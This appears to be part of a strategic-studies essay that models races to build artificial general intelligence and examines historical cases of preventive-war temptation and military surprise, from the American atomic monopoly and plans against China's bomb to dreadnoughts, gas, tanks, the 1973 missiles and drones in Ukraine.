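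### Races for a technology nobody has

War can also come before either side has the new weapon. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, a state may attack if its rival is more likely to get the weapon first, or if it expects that whoever gets the weapon first will fight to stop the other from getting it. A close race is safer in this respect than a lopsided one, because when both states have equal chances and would gain equally, the expected shift in power is zero and this motive is much weaker.

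*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A team can improve its chance of winning by neglecting safety, but the more the winner has neglected safety, the more likely a disaster becomes. The danger grows with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind could take the lead by cutting safety a little, and a leader that knows this has to cut safety too. Teams that do not know where they stand lack this reason to cut safety. Publishing accurate information about who is ahead could therefore make a race less safe, even if it made a preventive attack less likely.

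In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) object that this earlier model leaves out why the competitors invest. In their game, written for the American research organisation RAND, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

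Accelerating alone brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 20.

| Cost c | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Hold back alone | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

When the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both held back. When the cost is 30, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, because each country does best by matching the other. Each should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

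A technological surprise could end this restraint. If a breakthrough persuaded both governments that being first was worth 150 rather than 100, the gain from accelerating alone would rise from 20 to 32.5, which exceeds the cost of 30, and the governments would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. False news of a breakthrough would have the same effect if they believed it.

The game's result is pessimistic partly because it assumes that the harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that joins a race therefore adds no danger, and joining is always the best reply to a rival who has started. If joining increased the harm by more than 20 in this example, the country would do better to stay out. Whether a second reckless programme adds that much danger is an empirical question.

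Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let p be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round, C the interim return to each country when both hold back, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country keeps to the pace it chose at the start, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

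If the cost is 10, restraint requires C to exceed F by 1.1 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but by 10 when the chance is 50%. A warning that AGI is near therefore makes restraint harder. The condition also requires careful work to bring greater benefits than racing before AGI arrives, which is doubtful if faster development brings better products to market sooner.

Threats can help restrain both countries where interim profits do not. Both might hold back on the understanding that if one accelerates, the other will accelerate for good. This can work if AGI is probably far off and both earn more in the meantime if both hold back than if both race. But each must be able to see what pace the other has chosen, and such close monitoring could expose the secrets that each wants to protect.

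*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models a game in which the United States and China can harm each other's programmes. In the single-round game, cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome. Adding AGI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome. Abraham and colleagues reach a different result for repeated rounds. Repetition encourages restraint when a cheated country can retaliate later, but a weapon or first strike that removes the ability to retaliate would also remove that reason for restraint.

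Root finds that cooperation may be possible when the model includes cumulative risks that both countries share, such as misuse or loss of control, but both governments would have to believe in those risks. In the numerical example above, if one government thinks the loss from accelerating is 10 and the other thinks it is 30, the first will accelerate whatever the second does. By its own estimate, the second then gets a payoff of 30 if it joins the race and 10 if it does not, so it joins even though it thinks the race will leave both countries worse off.

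## Case histories of the atomic bomb and the long-range missile, 1945 to 1964

Between 1945 and 1964, two states hostile to the United States, the Soviet Union and China, acquired the atomic bomb, and the Soviet Union also reached space first. Under the bargaining models, American leaders had good reason to consider preventive war, because the United States was at first far stronger than either rival and they expected its advantage to fade. They did consider it, sometimes more seriously than they later admitted, but they never attacked.

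### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic attack on Hiroshima in August 1945 took Japan by surprise. It surprised Joseph Stalin less, because his spies had followed the American project for years, but it convinced him that the weapon mattered. Two weeks later he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build one. Power had shifted against the Soviet Union, which could not stop this by force because its aircraft could not reach the American bomb factories.

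The shift was smaller than it looked. According to declassified US figures, the country had 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and about 50 in mid-1948. Crews stored the early bombs in parts and needed about two days to assemble one, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. Most of the American army had gone home, and the Soviet army was strong enough to overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee under the US Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated that the current war plan, an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not bring about a surrender or seriously hinder a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

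American leaders tried to use their atomic monopoly for diplomatic gain, with little success. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped that it would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with over eastern Europe, but at the London conference of September 1945 he found the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as stubborn as ever. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union would have opened itself to inspection while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. Stalin would have had to reveal his secrets in return for a promise that the United States could break, and his government refused. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at a nuclear threat, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The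 blockade lasted almost 11 months, and the airlift of supplies to the city probably did more than the bombers to defeat it.

The shortage of bombs only partly explains why the United States did not dominate. By 1950 it had about 300, but its officials were not much more confident. In January of that year Truman ordered a review of strategy in light of the Soviet atomic programme. Paul Nitze of the State Department and a small group of colleagues wrote the resulting secret report, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). *NSC 68* judged that the United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but that the Soviet Union would not capitulate and could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also acknowledged that the United States was not prepared to threaten atomic attack to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

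Nitze's group believed that atomic superiority was holding back Soviet aggression for the time being. The monopoly may therefore have helped deter new attacks, even though it did not make Stalin give up what he already held. Nobody knows whether an open threat would have made him do so, because the United States never made one.

### The Soviet bomb and the argument for preventive war

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to make that threat. From 1945 he argued that it should use its monopoly to press the Soviet Union into an international authority over atomic weapons, and should be ready to fight if the Soviets refused. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, says that Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes to thwart the Soviet Union's rise. It cites his proposal as a precedent for the temptation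 states may feel to attack a rival's AI project.

Accounts differ on what Russell proposed. When newspapers reported that he had called for an attack in a talk at Westminster School in November 1948, he protested that he had only described the choices. In the early 1950s he denied ever having supported a preventive war, but in a BBC interview in 1959 he agreed that he had. He said he had expected the Soviets to give way, but that nobody can threaten war without being prepared to have the bluff called. He usually favored a conditional threat, which he hoped would make war unnecessary. Whether this counts as advocating preventive war depends on how much weight one gives to the condition. In bargaining terms, he wanted to use a fading advantage to obtain a settlement.

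The American advantage began to fade on August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. On September 3 an American aircraft detected radioactivity off the coast of Siberia, according to EBSCO's *Atomic Explosion in the USSR*. Burr (2009) describes how the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and scientific intelligence worked together to identify the cause. On September 9 the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) could report to Truman only that there was abnormal radioactive contamination over the North Pacific. The National Security Archive later published his report.

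On September 23, 1949, Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear test, partly to deny the Kremlin a triumph. According to the History News Network, the news shocked the Soviets, who had not known that the United States could detect a test. The test also shocked the Americans, whose analysts had expected it one to four years later. In his public *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) played down the surprise, saying that his government had always taken the probability of such a development into account.

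After the 1949 test, nobody could prevent the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union still needed years to build enough bombs and aircraft to threaten American cities. Nitze's group thought the danger could become disastrous in 1954. The surprise of 1949 was therefore an early warning of a much larger shift. On the bargaining account, the United States should have been most tempted to attack in the few years after the test.

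Some Americans were tempted by preventive war. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned the speech. Soon afterwards the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found from declassified records that such ideas were more common among officials in these years than earlier accounts had suggested.

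Nitze's group took the argument for war seriously before rejecting it. Its supporters claimed that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West in all but name, and that free countries might never mobilise fully except in a war. The group called the latter a powerful argument in the light of history. But the case for war depended on an attack strong enough to gain a decisive advantage, and NSC 68 contains three main reasons against one:

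- An atomic attack would probably lead to a long war, in which the Soviet Union occupied Western Europe and the fighting ruined it.
- Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and even more people in allied countries would doubt that the war was just.
- Victory would leave the United States with the task of building a stable order among nations that blamed it for the war.

If a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to begin, however, the group wanted the United States to strike first if possible. It thus rejected preventive attack but accepted pre-emptive attack. That distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because a frightened government may mistake preparations for defence for preparations to attack.

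### Rearmament and the hydrogen bomb

Nitze's group proposed to offset the coming shift by building up American and allied forces rather than by going to war. The United States could afford the buildup. In 1949 it spent about 6% of its $255 billion national product on its armed forces, or roughly $15 billion, while the Soviet Union spent about 14% of $65 billion, or roughly $9 billion. However, the group thought that the Soviets got considerably more fighting power for each dollar. A state with so much spare capacity can slow its decline peacefully, an option that the simplest bargaining models leave out.

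Truman did not commit to paying for the build-up until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The administration had requested less than $13 billion for the armed forces that spring, and the figure for 1951 exceeded $60 billion, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*. The Korean War was therefore a bigger cause of the build-up than the Soviet atomic test.

NSC-68 was written to persuade. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* recounts. The report compared rearmament with three unattractive alternatives: continuing as before, isolation and war. Rejecting preventive war made rearmament look moderate, so the report's arguments may not all explain why the United States held back.

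The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb followed more directly from the Soviet test. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against an all-out effort to build a weapon that might be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Truman overruled them on January 31, 1950, the same day he ordered the review of strategy. The possibility that the Soviets could build such a weapon first strongly influenced his decision. Langan Riekhof and Lin count the Soviet test as one of several influences on the American thermonuclear programme, which is fair, because some scientists had wanted the weapon since the Second World War.

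The United States tested its first full thermonuclear device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a less advanced weapon that drew part of its power from fusion, and in 1955 it tested a true hydrogen bomb. Truman had avoided being surprised again, but the American lead was short, and each side could soon do far more damage than before. The surprise of 1949 had led to a race, as the models predict when neither side can verify that the other is holding back.

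### Sputnik, 1957

Sputnik affected American politics more than the military balance. About six weeks before the launch, the Soviet Union had successfully flown the rocket that carried it, the R-7, as an intercontinental missile. The prospect of a missile that could reach an American city in half an hour was serious, but the Soviets had few such missiles, and the United States had a far larger force of nuclear bombers. A few days after the launch, President Eisenhower said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

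Many politicians and journalists did not share Eisenhower's calm about Sputnik. The physicist Edward Teller said that the United States had lost a battle more important than Pearl Harbor. In November 1957 the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board, and in December the rocket meant to launch the first American satellite exploded on the pad in front of television cameras. Lyndon Johnson, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, held hearings on American defences. The Gaither committee, a panel of experts that Eisenhower had appointed before Sputnik, secretly warned him that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959. The press soon learned its conclusions.

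Eisenhower resisted the most expensive proposals, but the pressure had lasting effects on the government. In 1958 it founded the space agency NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which took on advanced military research and came to describe its mission as preventing technological surprise. Congress also funded education in science and languages. The United States had been working urgently on long-range missiles since the mid-1950s, so Sputnik accelerated the build-up rather than starting it.

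The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. As president, he continued to expand the American missile force after intelligence showed that the United States was ahead. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 41 submarines with Polaris missiles. Khrushchev's bluff brought him prestige at first, but it also helped to produce this American superiority.

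Neither government seriously considered attacking the other because of Sputnik. By 1957 both had hydrogen bombs, and American leaders could not be sure of destroying every Soviet bomber before it took off. The danger from Sputnik came later and indirectly. To reassure European allies after the launch, Eisenhower offered them medium-range missiles, and by 1962 some of these were operational in Turkey. That year Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, within range of much of the United States. Langan Riekhof and Lin consider this a strategic surprise because the Soviets dared to put the missiles there, since Washington already knew that they had them.

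The Cuban missile crisis was probably the closest the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war, and it ended partly because Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The United States had put them there in reaction to Sputnik, but Sputnik was at most one cause of the crisis. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he might have acted without the missiles in Turkey. Still, the reaction to a surprise can create the conditions for a crisis years later, and models of a single decision to attack do not capture that risk.

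### Plans to stop China's bomb

The United States had more warning of China's bomb than of the Soviet Union's. Mao Zedong started the Chinese programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait, and Soviet help began to decline in 1959. American analysts estimated in December 1960 that a first test was most likely in 1963. Kennedy therefore had years to act against a much weaker country that could not strike the American mainland. If fear of decline is enough to cause a preventive attack, this situation should have led him to order one.

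McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, claimed in 1988 that discussions of preventive action against China's nuclear program were just talk. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that they went much further. In January 1963, Bundy told CIA director John McCone that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be intolerable and that the United States should be prepared to take some form of action. In April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to coerce China into accepting a nuclear test ban. The list included sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air attacks on Chinese nuclear facilities, and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon.

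Even Curtis LeMay, the Air Force general who signed the covering memorandum and had a reputation for favouring force, called its overt use unrealistic. China might sign a test ban under pressure and then break it, an example of the commitment problem. The United States also risked retaliation and a wider war if it acted alone. The chiefs thought that Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender to American demands.

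In July 1963 Kennedy therefore told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent China's nuclear development, or accept American action. Burr and Richelson think Kennedy was asking about possible military action, but the historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that he had anything so specific in mind. Khrushchev was not interested. He said China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, since those without nuclear weapons shouted loudest.

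Washington also had little to offer Khrushchev. The Soviets opposed the multilateral force, a planned NATO fleet of nuclear missiles that would give West Germany some say in nuclear decisions. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving it up, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved. Khrushchev also had his own reason to refuse, since a plot with the United States against another communist state would have badly damaged his standing in the communist world if it had leaked.

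After Moscow refused, American officials considered ways to act without it. At the end of July the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to delay the programme by conventional bombing. The plan they finished in December needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack as well. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, came to Washington and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether it was possible to fly 300 to 500 men to a site as distant as Baotou in northern China without losing the aircraft. He had approved the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier and did not want another operation based on hope. The CIA and Taiwan nevertheless agreed to study raids.

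Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the best case against attacking. In an October 1963 study, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia for the indefinite future. Chinese leaders would have every reason to be cautious, because the United States could devastate China without risking a Chinese strike on American territory. He expected them to gain prestige and perhaps some influence over nervous neighbours, which the United States could counter by reassuring its allies. If he was right, the shift in power was too small to justify a war.

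In April 1964 Johnson finished a study of the means of attack. It found that a Taiwanese team of 100 men might badly damage a single site, but that destroying the facilities completely from the air would take too many flights. Even a successful attack would delay China by only four or five years, and China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson did see real advantages in success, above all that India and Japan would have less reason to build their own bombs.

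He also warned that American intelligence might not know all the targets, and it turned out to be badly mistaken about the ones it knew. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for the reactor that would produce it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Analysts thought that plant was incomplete, but it had produced its first satisfactory material by mid-January 1964. A raid on Baotou later that year might have started a war without damaging the plant that supplied the bomb's uranium.

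On September 15, 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test seemed near, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended letting it happen rather than taking unprovoked action alone, and he agreed. They left open an attack on the nuclear sites if fighting broke out with China for some other reason. They also wanted to approach Moscow again about options that ranged from a joint warning against tests to cooperation in preventive military action, according to the record quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. Ten days later Bundy sounded out the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who treated a Chinese bomb as a given and said it would not matter to either of their countries.

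Washington made better use of its warning in public. On September 29 the State Department announced that a Chinese test might come soon, and officials stressed that China was far from having the means to deliver a bomb. After the test on October 16, American diplomats found the world's reaction relatively restrained. China's scientific achievement impressed many people in Asia, but the test did not cause the kind of shock that Sputnik had. The announcement may have helped, but so may the fact that four other countries had already tested bombs.

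The Star's *How China used a ‘paper tiger’ to emerge as a nuclear weapon superpower* (2024) reports that by August 1964 Chinese leaders had intelligence that the Americans, or even the Soviets, might be considering action against their nuclear facilities. Mao said that the bomb was meant to scare others and not necessarily to be used. In its statement on the day of the test, the Government of China (1964) promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Such a promise is easy to make, and Washington had no reason to rely on it. But China's later caution was closer to Robert Johnson's forecast than to Kennedy's fears.

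Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. That is likely, though "undoubtedly" is too strong for an event that did not happen. Restraint also had a harmful consequence that Johnson had foreseen. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly in response to China, and Pakistan then pursued a bomb in response to India.

### Why the United States did not attack

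The two occasions on which American officials examined a preventive attack most closely differed in several ways.

| | Soviet Union, 1950 | China, 1964 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely retaliation | Occupation of Western Europe | Attacks on Taiwan or American bases in East Asia |
| Likely result of an attack | Heavy damage without surrender | A delay of four or five years |
| Position of other governments | Allies would suffer most from the war | Moscow refused to take part |
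| Main alternative | Rapid rearmament | Reliance on existing nuclear superiority |

The obvious explanation for American restraint in 1950 is that an attack meant a third world war. Fear of the consequences explains restraint in 1964 less well, because China could do the United States little direct harm. The risk was that a raid would grow into a larger war in Asia or bring the Soviet Union back to China's side. President Johnson was anxious to avoid both while he was becoming more involved in Vietnam and campaigning for election as the candidate of peace.

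Doubt about military success is present in both cases and has the best support in the records. Harmon's committee, Nitze's group and Robert Johnson all judged that an attack would leave the enemy able to recover or fight on. Their judgments fit Leventoğlu and Slantchev's doubt that fighting solves the problem of a shift in power. Had American leaders believed that one raid would end China's programme for good, the political objections would have been harder to sustain.

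Many Americans sincerely objected to an unprovoked attack on moral grounds, but it is hard to show that their objections decided anything. In 1950 Nitze's group called a surprise attack morally corrosive, but in February 1963, as a Pentagon official, he asked the Joint Chiefs how to coerce China. In 1965, as secretary of the navy, he joined other officials in proposing to sink China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. According to one of his officials, Kennedy mused about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy the Chinese facilities. A leader who wants to attack anonymously is worried about blame and retaliation at least as much as about whether the attack is right. Moral opinion probably mattered mostly through its political effects, since the United States would have lost support abroad if it had launched an unprovoked attack.

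Alliances restrained the United States in two ways. In 1950 the Soviet army could have retaliated against Western Europe for an American attack. In 1963 commitments to the same allies made it harder to offer Khrushchev a deal over China. He might have refused any offer, but if he had accepted one, the Joint Chiefs' main objection to attacking China would have been much weaker.

Khrushchev's refusal and the change of president in November 1963 are therefore also the best evidence that luck played a part. Kennedy had spoken of a menace before anyone had given him a thorough analysis of the threat, and he was dead by the time Robert Johnson finished his study of a possible attack. Nobody can say what Kennedy would have done in autumn 1964, but his doubts about the commando raid suggest that he too might have held back.

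### How much weight four cases can bear

These cases disprove the claim that a government will attack whenever it expects a hostile rival to become much stronger, but they are weak evidence of how often it will. If each of the four episodes had a 20% chance of leading to war, the chance that all four would end peacefully was 41%, so the peaceful record is compatible with a serious risk. If each had a 50% chance of leading to war, the chance that all would end peacefully was 6%, or 25% if only the Soviet and Chinese programmes count as real opportunities for a preventive attack.

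The calculation is also too generous, because it treats the episodes as independent. Each time, the United States was the government that could have attacked, and some of the same people advised it. A different government facing the same shift might have chosen otherwise. In August 1969, during fighting on the Sino-Soviet border, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear facilities, five years after Dobrynin had told Bundy that a Chinese bomb was of no importance. Historians still do not know whether the threat was serious. Other governments have since bombed suspected nuclear sites, so American restraint in these years was not a general rule.

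American records show much of what advisers told presidents, though Robert Johnson's study of an attack was still mostly classified when Burr and Richelson wrote. Far less has been released about Soviet and Chinese deliberations. The cases are therefore better evidence of how the United States, the stronger power, decided not to attack than of how its weaker rivals judged the danger to themselves.

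## Case histories of new weapons, from the Dreadnought to the drone

The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Most other leads in weaponry since 1900 have been shorter, and surprised armies have often found a partial countermeasure within days. How much the side with the new weapon gained depended largely on what it did before its opponents caught up or adapted.

| Case | Initial effect | Time to a countermeasure or copy | Effect on the war or rivalry |
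|---|---|---|---|
| HMS Dreadnought, 1906 | Made all earlier battleships outdated, including Britain's own | About three years to the first German equivalents | A costlier race, in which Britain stayed ahead |
| Chlorine gas at Ypres, April 1915 | Opened a gap of about 6 km in the Allied line | Days to crude masks, five months to a British gas attack | No breakthrough, and both sides used gas until 1918 |
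| Massed tanks at Cambrai, November 1917 | Broke the German line on a 12 km front within hours | Ten days to a successful counter-attack | Little lasting gain in ground, but a method the Allies used again in 1918 |
| Egyptian missiles, October 1973 | Heavy Israeli losses of tanks and aircraft | Days to new tactics, about ten days to a breach in the missile belt | Israel recovered militarily, and Egypt later regained Sinai by treaty |
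| Small drones in Ukraine, from 2022 | Let small units find and hit targets cheaply | Weeks to months for many changes | Heavy losses on both sides and no lasting monopoly |

### The Dreadnought

Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in February 1906, four months after starting to build it. It carried ten 12-inch guns, where earlier battleships usually had four, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. An Italian engineer had already argued for such a ship in print in 1903, and the United States and Japan were planning their own. Other navies were surprised mainly by how quickly Britain built it.

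According to *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006), Britain's haste in building the Dreadnought signalled to Germany that Britain could build more and bigger ships, and faster. German ships of that size would also be too large for the Kiel Canal, which joins the Baltic to the North Sea. Germany would have to widen and deepen the canal, and in theory the cost would keep Germany out of the naval race.

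Germany paid for the canal and built its own dreadnoughts, the first of which entered service in late 1909. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who directed the German build-up, viewed the years from 1906 to 1910 with alarm, according to the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's essay *Cavalry to Computer* in The National Interest. Britain did not attack during those years. John Fisher, the admiral behind the Dreadnought, suggested to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour, but the king told him he must be mad, and the government never took up the idea.

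The new ship also reduced Britain's lead over Germany. Britain had at least twice as many of the older battleships, and these now counted for much less. Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that this helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because a newer navy did not have a large outdated fleet to replace. That is true, but Britain could not have prevented the change by holding back, since other countries were about to build similar ships, and it was probably better off going first. When war began in 1914, Britain still had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones.

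The naval race embittered relations between the two countries and helped push Britain towards France and Russia. Its effect on the timing of the war is less clear. In December 1912 Tirpitz asked the Kaiser to put off any war for a year and a half, partly because work on the canal was unfinished. The German navy had a reason to wait because it was behind, whereas German generals expected Russia to overtake them and wanted war soon.

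### Gas and tanks in the First World War

On April 22, 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. The French and Algerian defenders fled or choked. The Germans advanced about 3 km through the gap and stopped, because their high command had treated the attack largely as an experiment and had kept no large reserve to follow it up. The Allies had partial warning from a German deserter who had described the cylinders about a week earlier, but their commanders had done little about it.

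Allied soldiers covered their faces with wet cloth within days, and better masks followed. Britain released chlorine of its own at Loos in September, where some of it drifted back over British troops. Germany's surprise had gained it a few square kilometres, but had also started a form of warfare in which the prevailing wind blew towards German lines.

Britain made a similar mistake with the tank. It first used a few dozen on the Somme in September 1916, so the Germans already knew about tanks when Britain attacked at Cambrai on November 20, 1917. The number of tanks, nearly 500, and the lack of the usual long bombardment beforehand still surprised them. The speed of the breakthrough surprised British commanders too, and The National Interest notes that they had made no plans to exploit it.

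Better plans might not have helped much. By nightfall about 180 tanks were out of action, more from breakdowns and ditches than from German fire. Tanks of that period weighed about 30 tons and had engines of up to 100 horsepower, according to Weapons and Warfare, while Second World War tanks of similar weight had more than 400. The German army counter-attacked on November 30 and soon took back about as much ground as it had lost. Germany built only about 20 tanks of its own and relied on field guns and anti-tank rifles instead. Tanks contributed to the Allied victories of 1918, but a large attack still put most of the tanks involved out of action within days.

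A commander with a new weapon has to choose between using it early, in small numbers, and waiting until there is enough of it to matter. Early use gives the enemy time to prepare, while waiting risks discovery and leaves faults undetected. Handel's *Technological Surprise in War* notes that such planning is harder because inventors do not know what soldiers want and soldiers do not know what science could give them. The German command at Ypres fits this description, since it had no plan for following up when its weapon worked.

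### The missiles of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of Soviet Sagger missiles, which a soldier could steer into a tank from a distance. Soviet anti-aircraft missiles protected the infantry from the Israeli air force. The Israeli division holding the canal had about 290 tanks and lost well over half of them in a day. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in the war, many of them in the first few days.

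Israeli intelligence knew about these weapons. *On Flexibility* uses the Israeli scholar Efraim Kam's distinction between surprise by an unknown weapon, such as the Japanese torpedo at Pearl Harbor, and surprise by a known weapon whose effect the victim has misjudged. It puts the Sagger in the second group. Israel had not expected so many Saggers, and it had sent tanks forward without enough infantry or artillery to suppress the missile crews.

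Israeli crews learned within days to watch for launches, keep moving and fire at the operators. On October 14 Egypt sent its tanks beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles and lost more than 200. Israeli troops then crossed the canal and destroyed missile batteries from the ground, which let Israeli aircraft operate there again. By the ceasefire they had surrounded an Egyptian army.

The missiles also help explain why the war began. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike deep inside Israel, but the missiles let Egypt fight a limited war without waiting for those aircraft. Israel saw little need to make concessions to a state that it thought too weak to attack, and Egypt could not have proved otherwise without giving up surprise. This resembles Fearon's account of war caused by private information much more than preventive war.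 The underlying cause was that Egypt wanted Sinai back, but the missiles made an attack look feasible.

Egypt's advantage lasted about ten days, which was long enough for President Anwar Sadat, who wanted to break a diplomatic deadlock more than to defeat the Israeli army. Israel returned Sinai under the peace treaty of 1979. A state with limited aims can therefore gain a good deal from a surprise that its enemy soon overcomes.

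### Drones in Ukraine

Small drones surprised most observers because the technology was so ordinary. Tracy cites them as an effective weapon that forecasters largely missed while warning of revolutions in cyberwar and 3-D printed nuclear weapons. By 2023 both armies were flying hobby quadcopters and large numbers of explosive racing drones, which pilots steer by camera.

The obvious defence against drones was to jam their radio links, and pilots responded by changing frequencies. In spring 2024 Russian units began to fly drones controlled through a long, thin fibre-optic cable, which gives off no radio signal to jam. Ukraine had its own in significant numbers by early 2025. Both armies hung nets over supply roads, and Ukraine built cheap drones to ram other drones. People involved in the war commonly say that a new frequency or design keeps its advantage for weeks or a few months. These estimates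 are rough, and some come from companies that sell drones, but the spread of fibre-optic drones suggests that even a useful design change gives a lead of less than a year.

A weapon can remain dangerous even when armies adapt to it quickly. Drones caused a large share of the casualties in 2024 and 2025. They also made it dangerous to gather troops or vehicles near the front, which made big advances difficult for both armies.

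In June 2025 Ukraine also achieved surprise with a familiar weapon by using it in a new place. Its security service hid more than 100 small drones in trucks deep inside Russia and launched them at air bases, where they destroyed or damaged nuclear-capable bombers. Russia responded with conventional strikes. This one case of restraint, in a war already three years old, is weak evidence of how a state would react to such an attack in peacetime.

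More expensive weapons in the same war have also lost their power to surprise. Russia claimed that its Tsirkon missile flew at nine times the speed of sound, and before its first reported use in February 2024 many analysts expected it to evade missile defences. Tracy notes that by the end of that year Ukraine had reportedly shot down slightly more than a third of those fired. The missile was still useful, since most got through, but analysts came to treat it as an ordinary weapon. By contrast, they had paid little attention to glide bombs, which date from the Second World War, and took them seriously only once Russia used them. Tracy argues that such corrections are typical, though he exempts nuclear weapons.

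### Who recovers

An army can't adapt to a weapon it has not noticed. *Desired organizational characteristics* (2021), citing Handel, reports that the Germans turned their 88 mm gun on British tanks in 1941 and that the British did not notice for several months. The pattern of shock, countermeasure and restored balance that Kott draws from Handel's work therefore depends on good reporting from the front as well as clever engineers.

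Finkel, an Israeli colonel who headed his army's doctrine department, wrote *On Flexibility* to explain why some armies recover faster than others. Marcus (2014), reviewing the book for the journal *Parameters*, describes Finkel's scale of recovery. At the top, the army recovers completely and devises a response that challenges the enemy. Below that, it neutralises the damage or only reduces it, and an army that can do neither has failed.

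Finkel examined seven cases and found four recoveries and three failures. The German army recovered from the Soviet T-34 tank and from British chaff, and Israel recovered in 1973. The French failed against the German attack of 1940, the British were slow to cope with German armour, and the Soviet army failed in Afghanistan. He attributes the difference to flexibility in doctrine, organisation, equipment and command, and to how quickly an army passes on what it learns. He therefore trusts preparing to adapt more than predicting the next surprise.

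That is plausible, but seven cases are too few to establish it, and it is easy to call an army flexible once we know it recovered. An army can also recover and still lose the war. Germany adapted well to the T-34 and to chaff but lost because its enemies had more men, factories and fuel.

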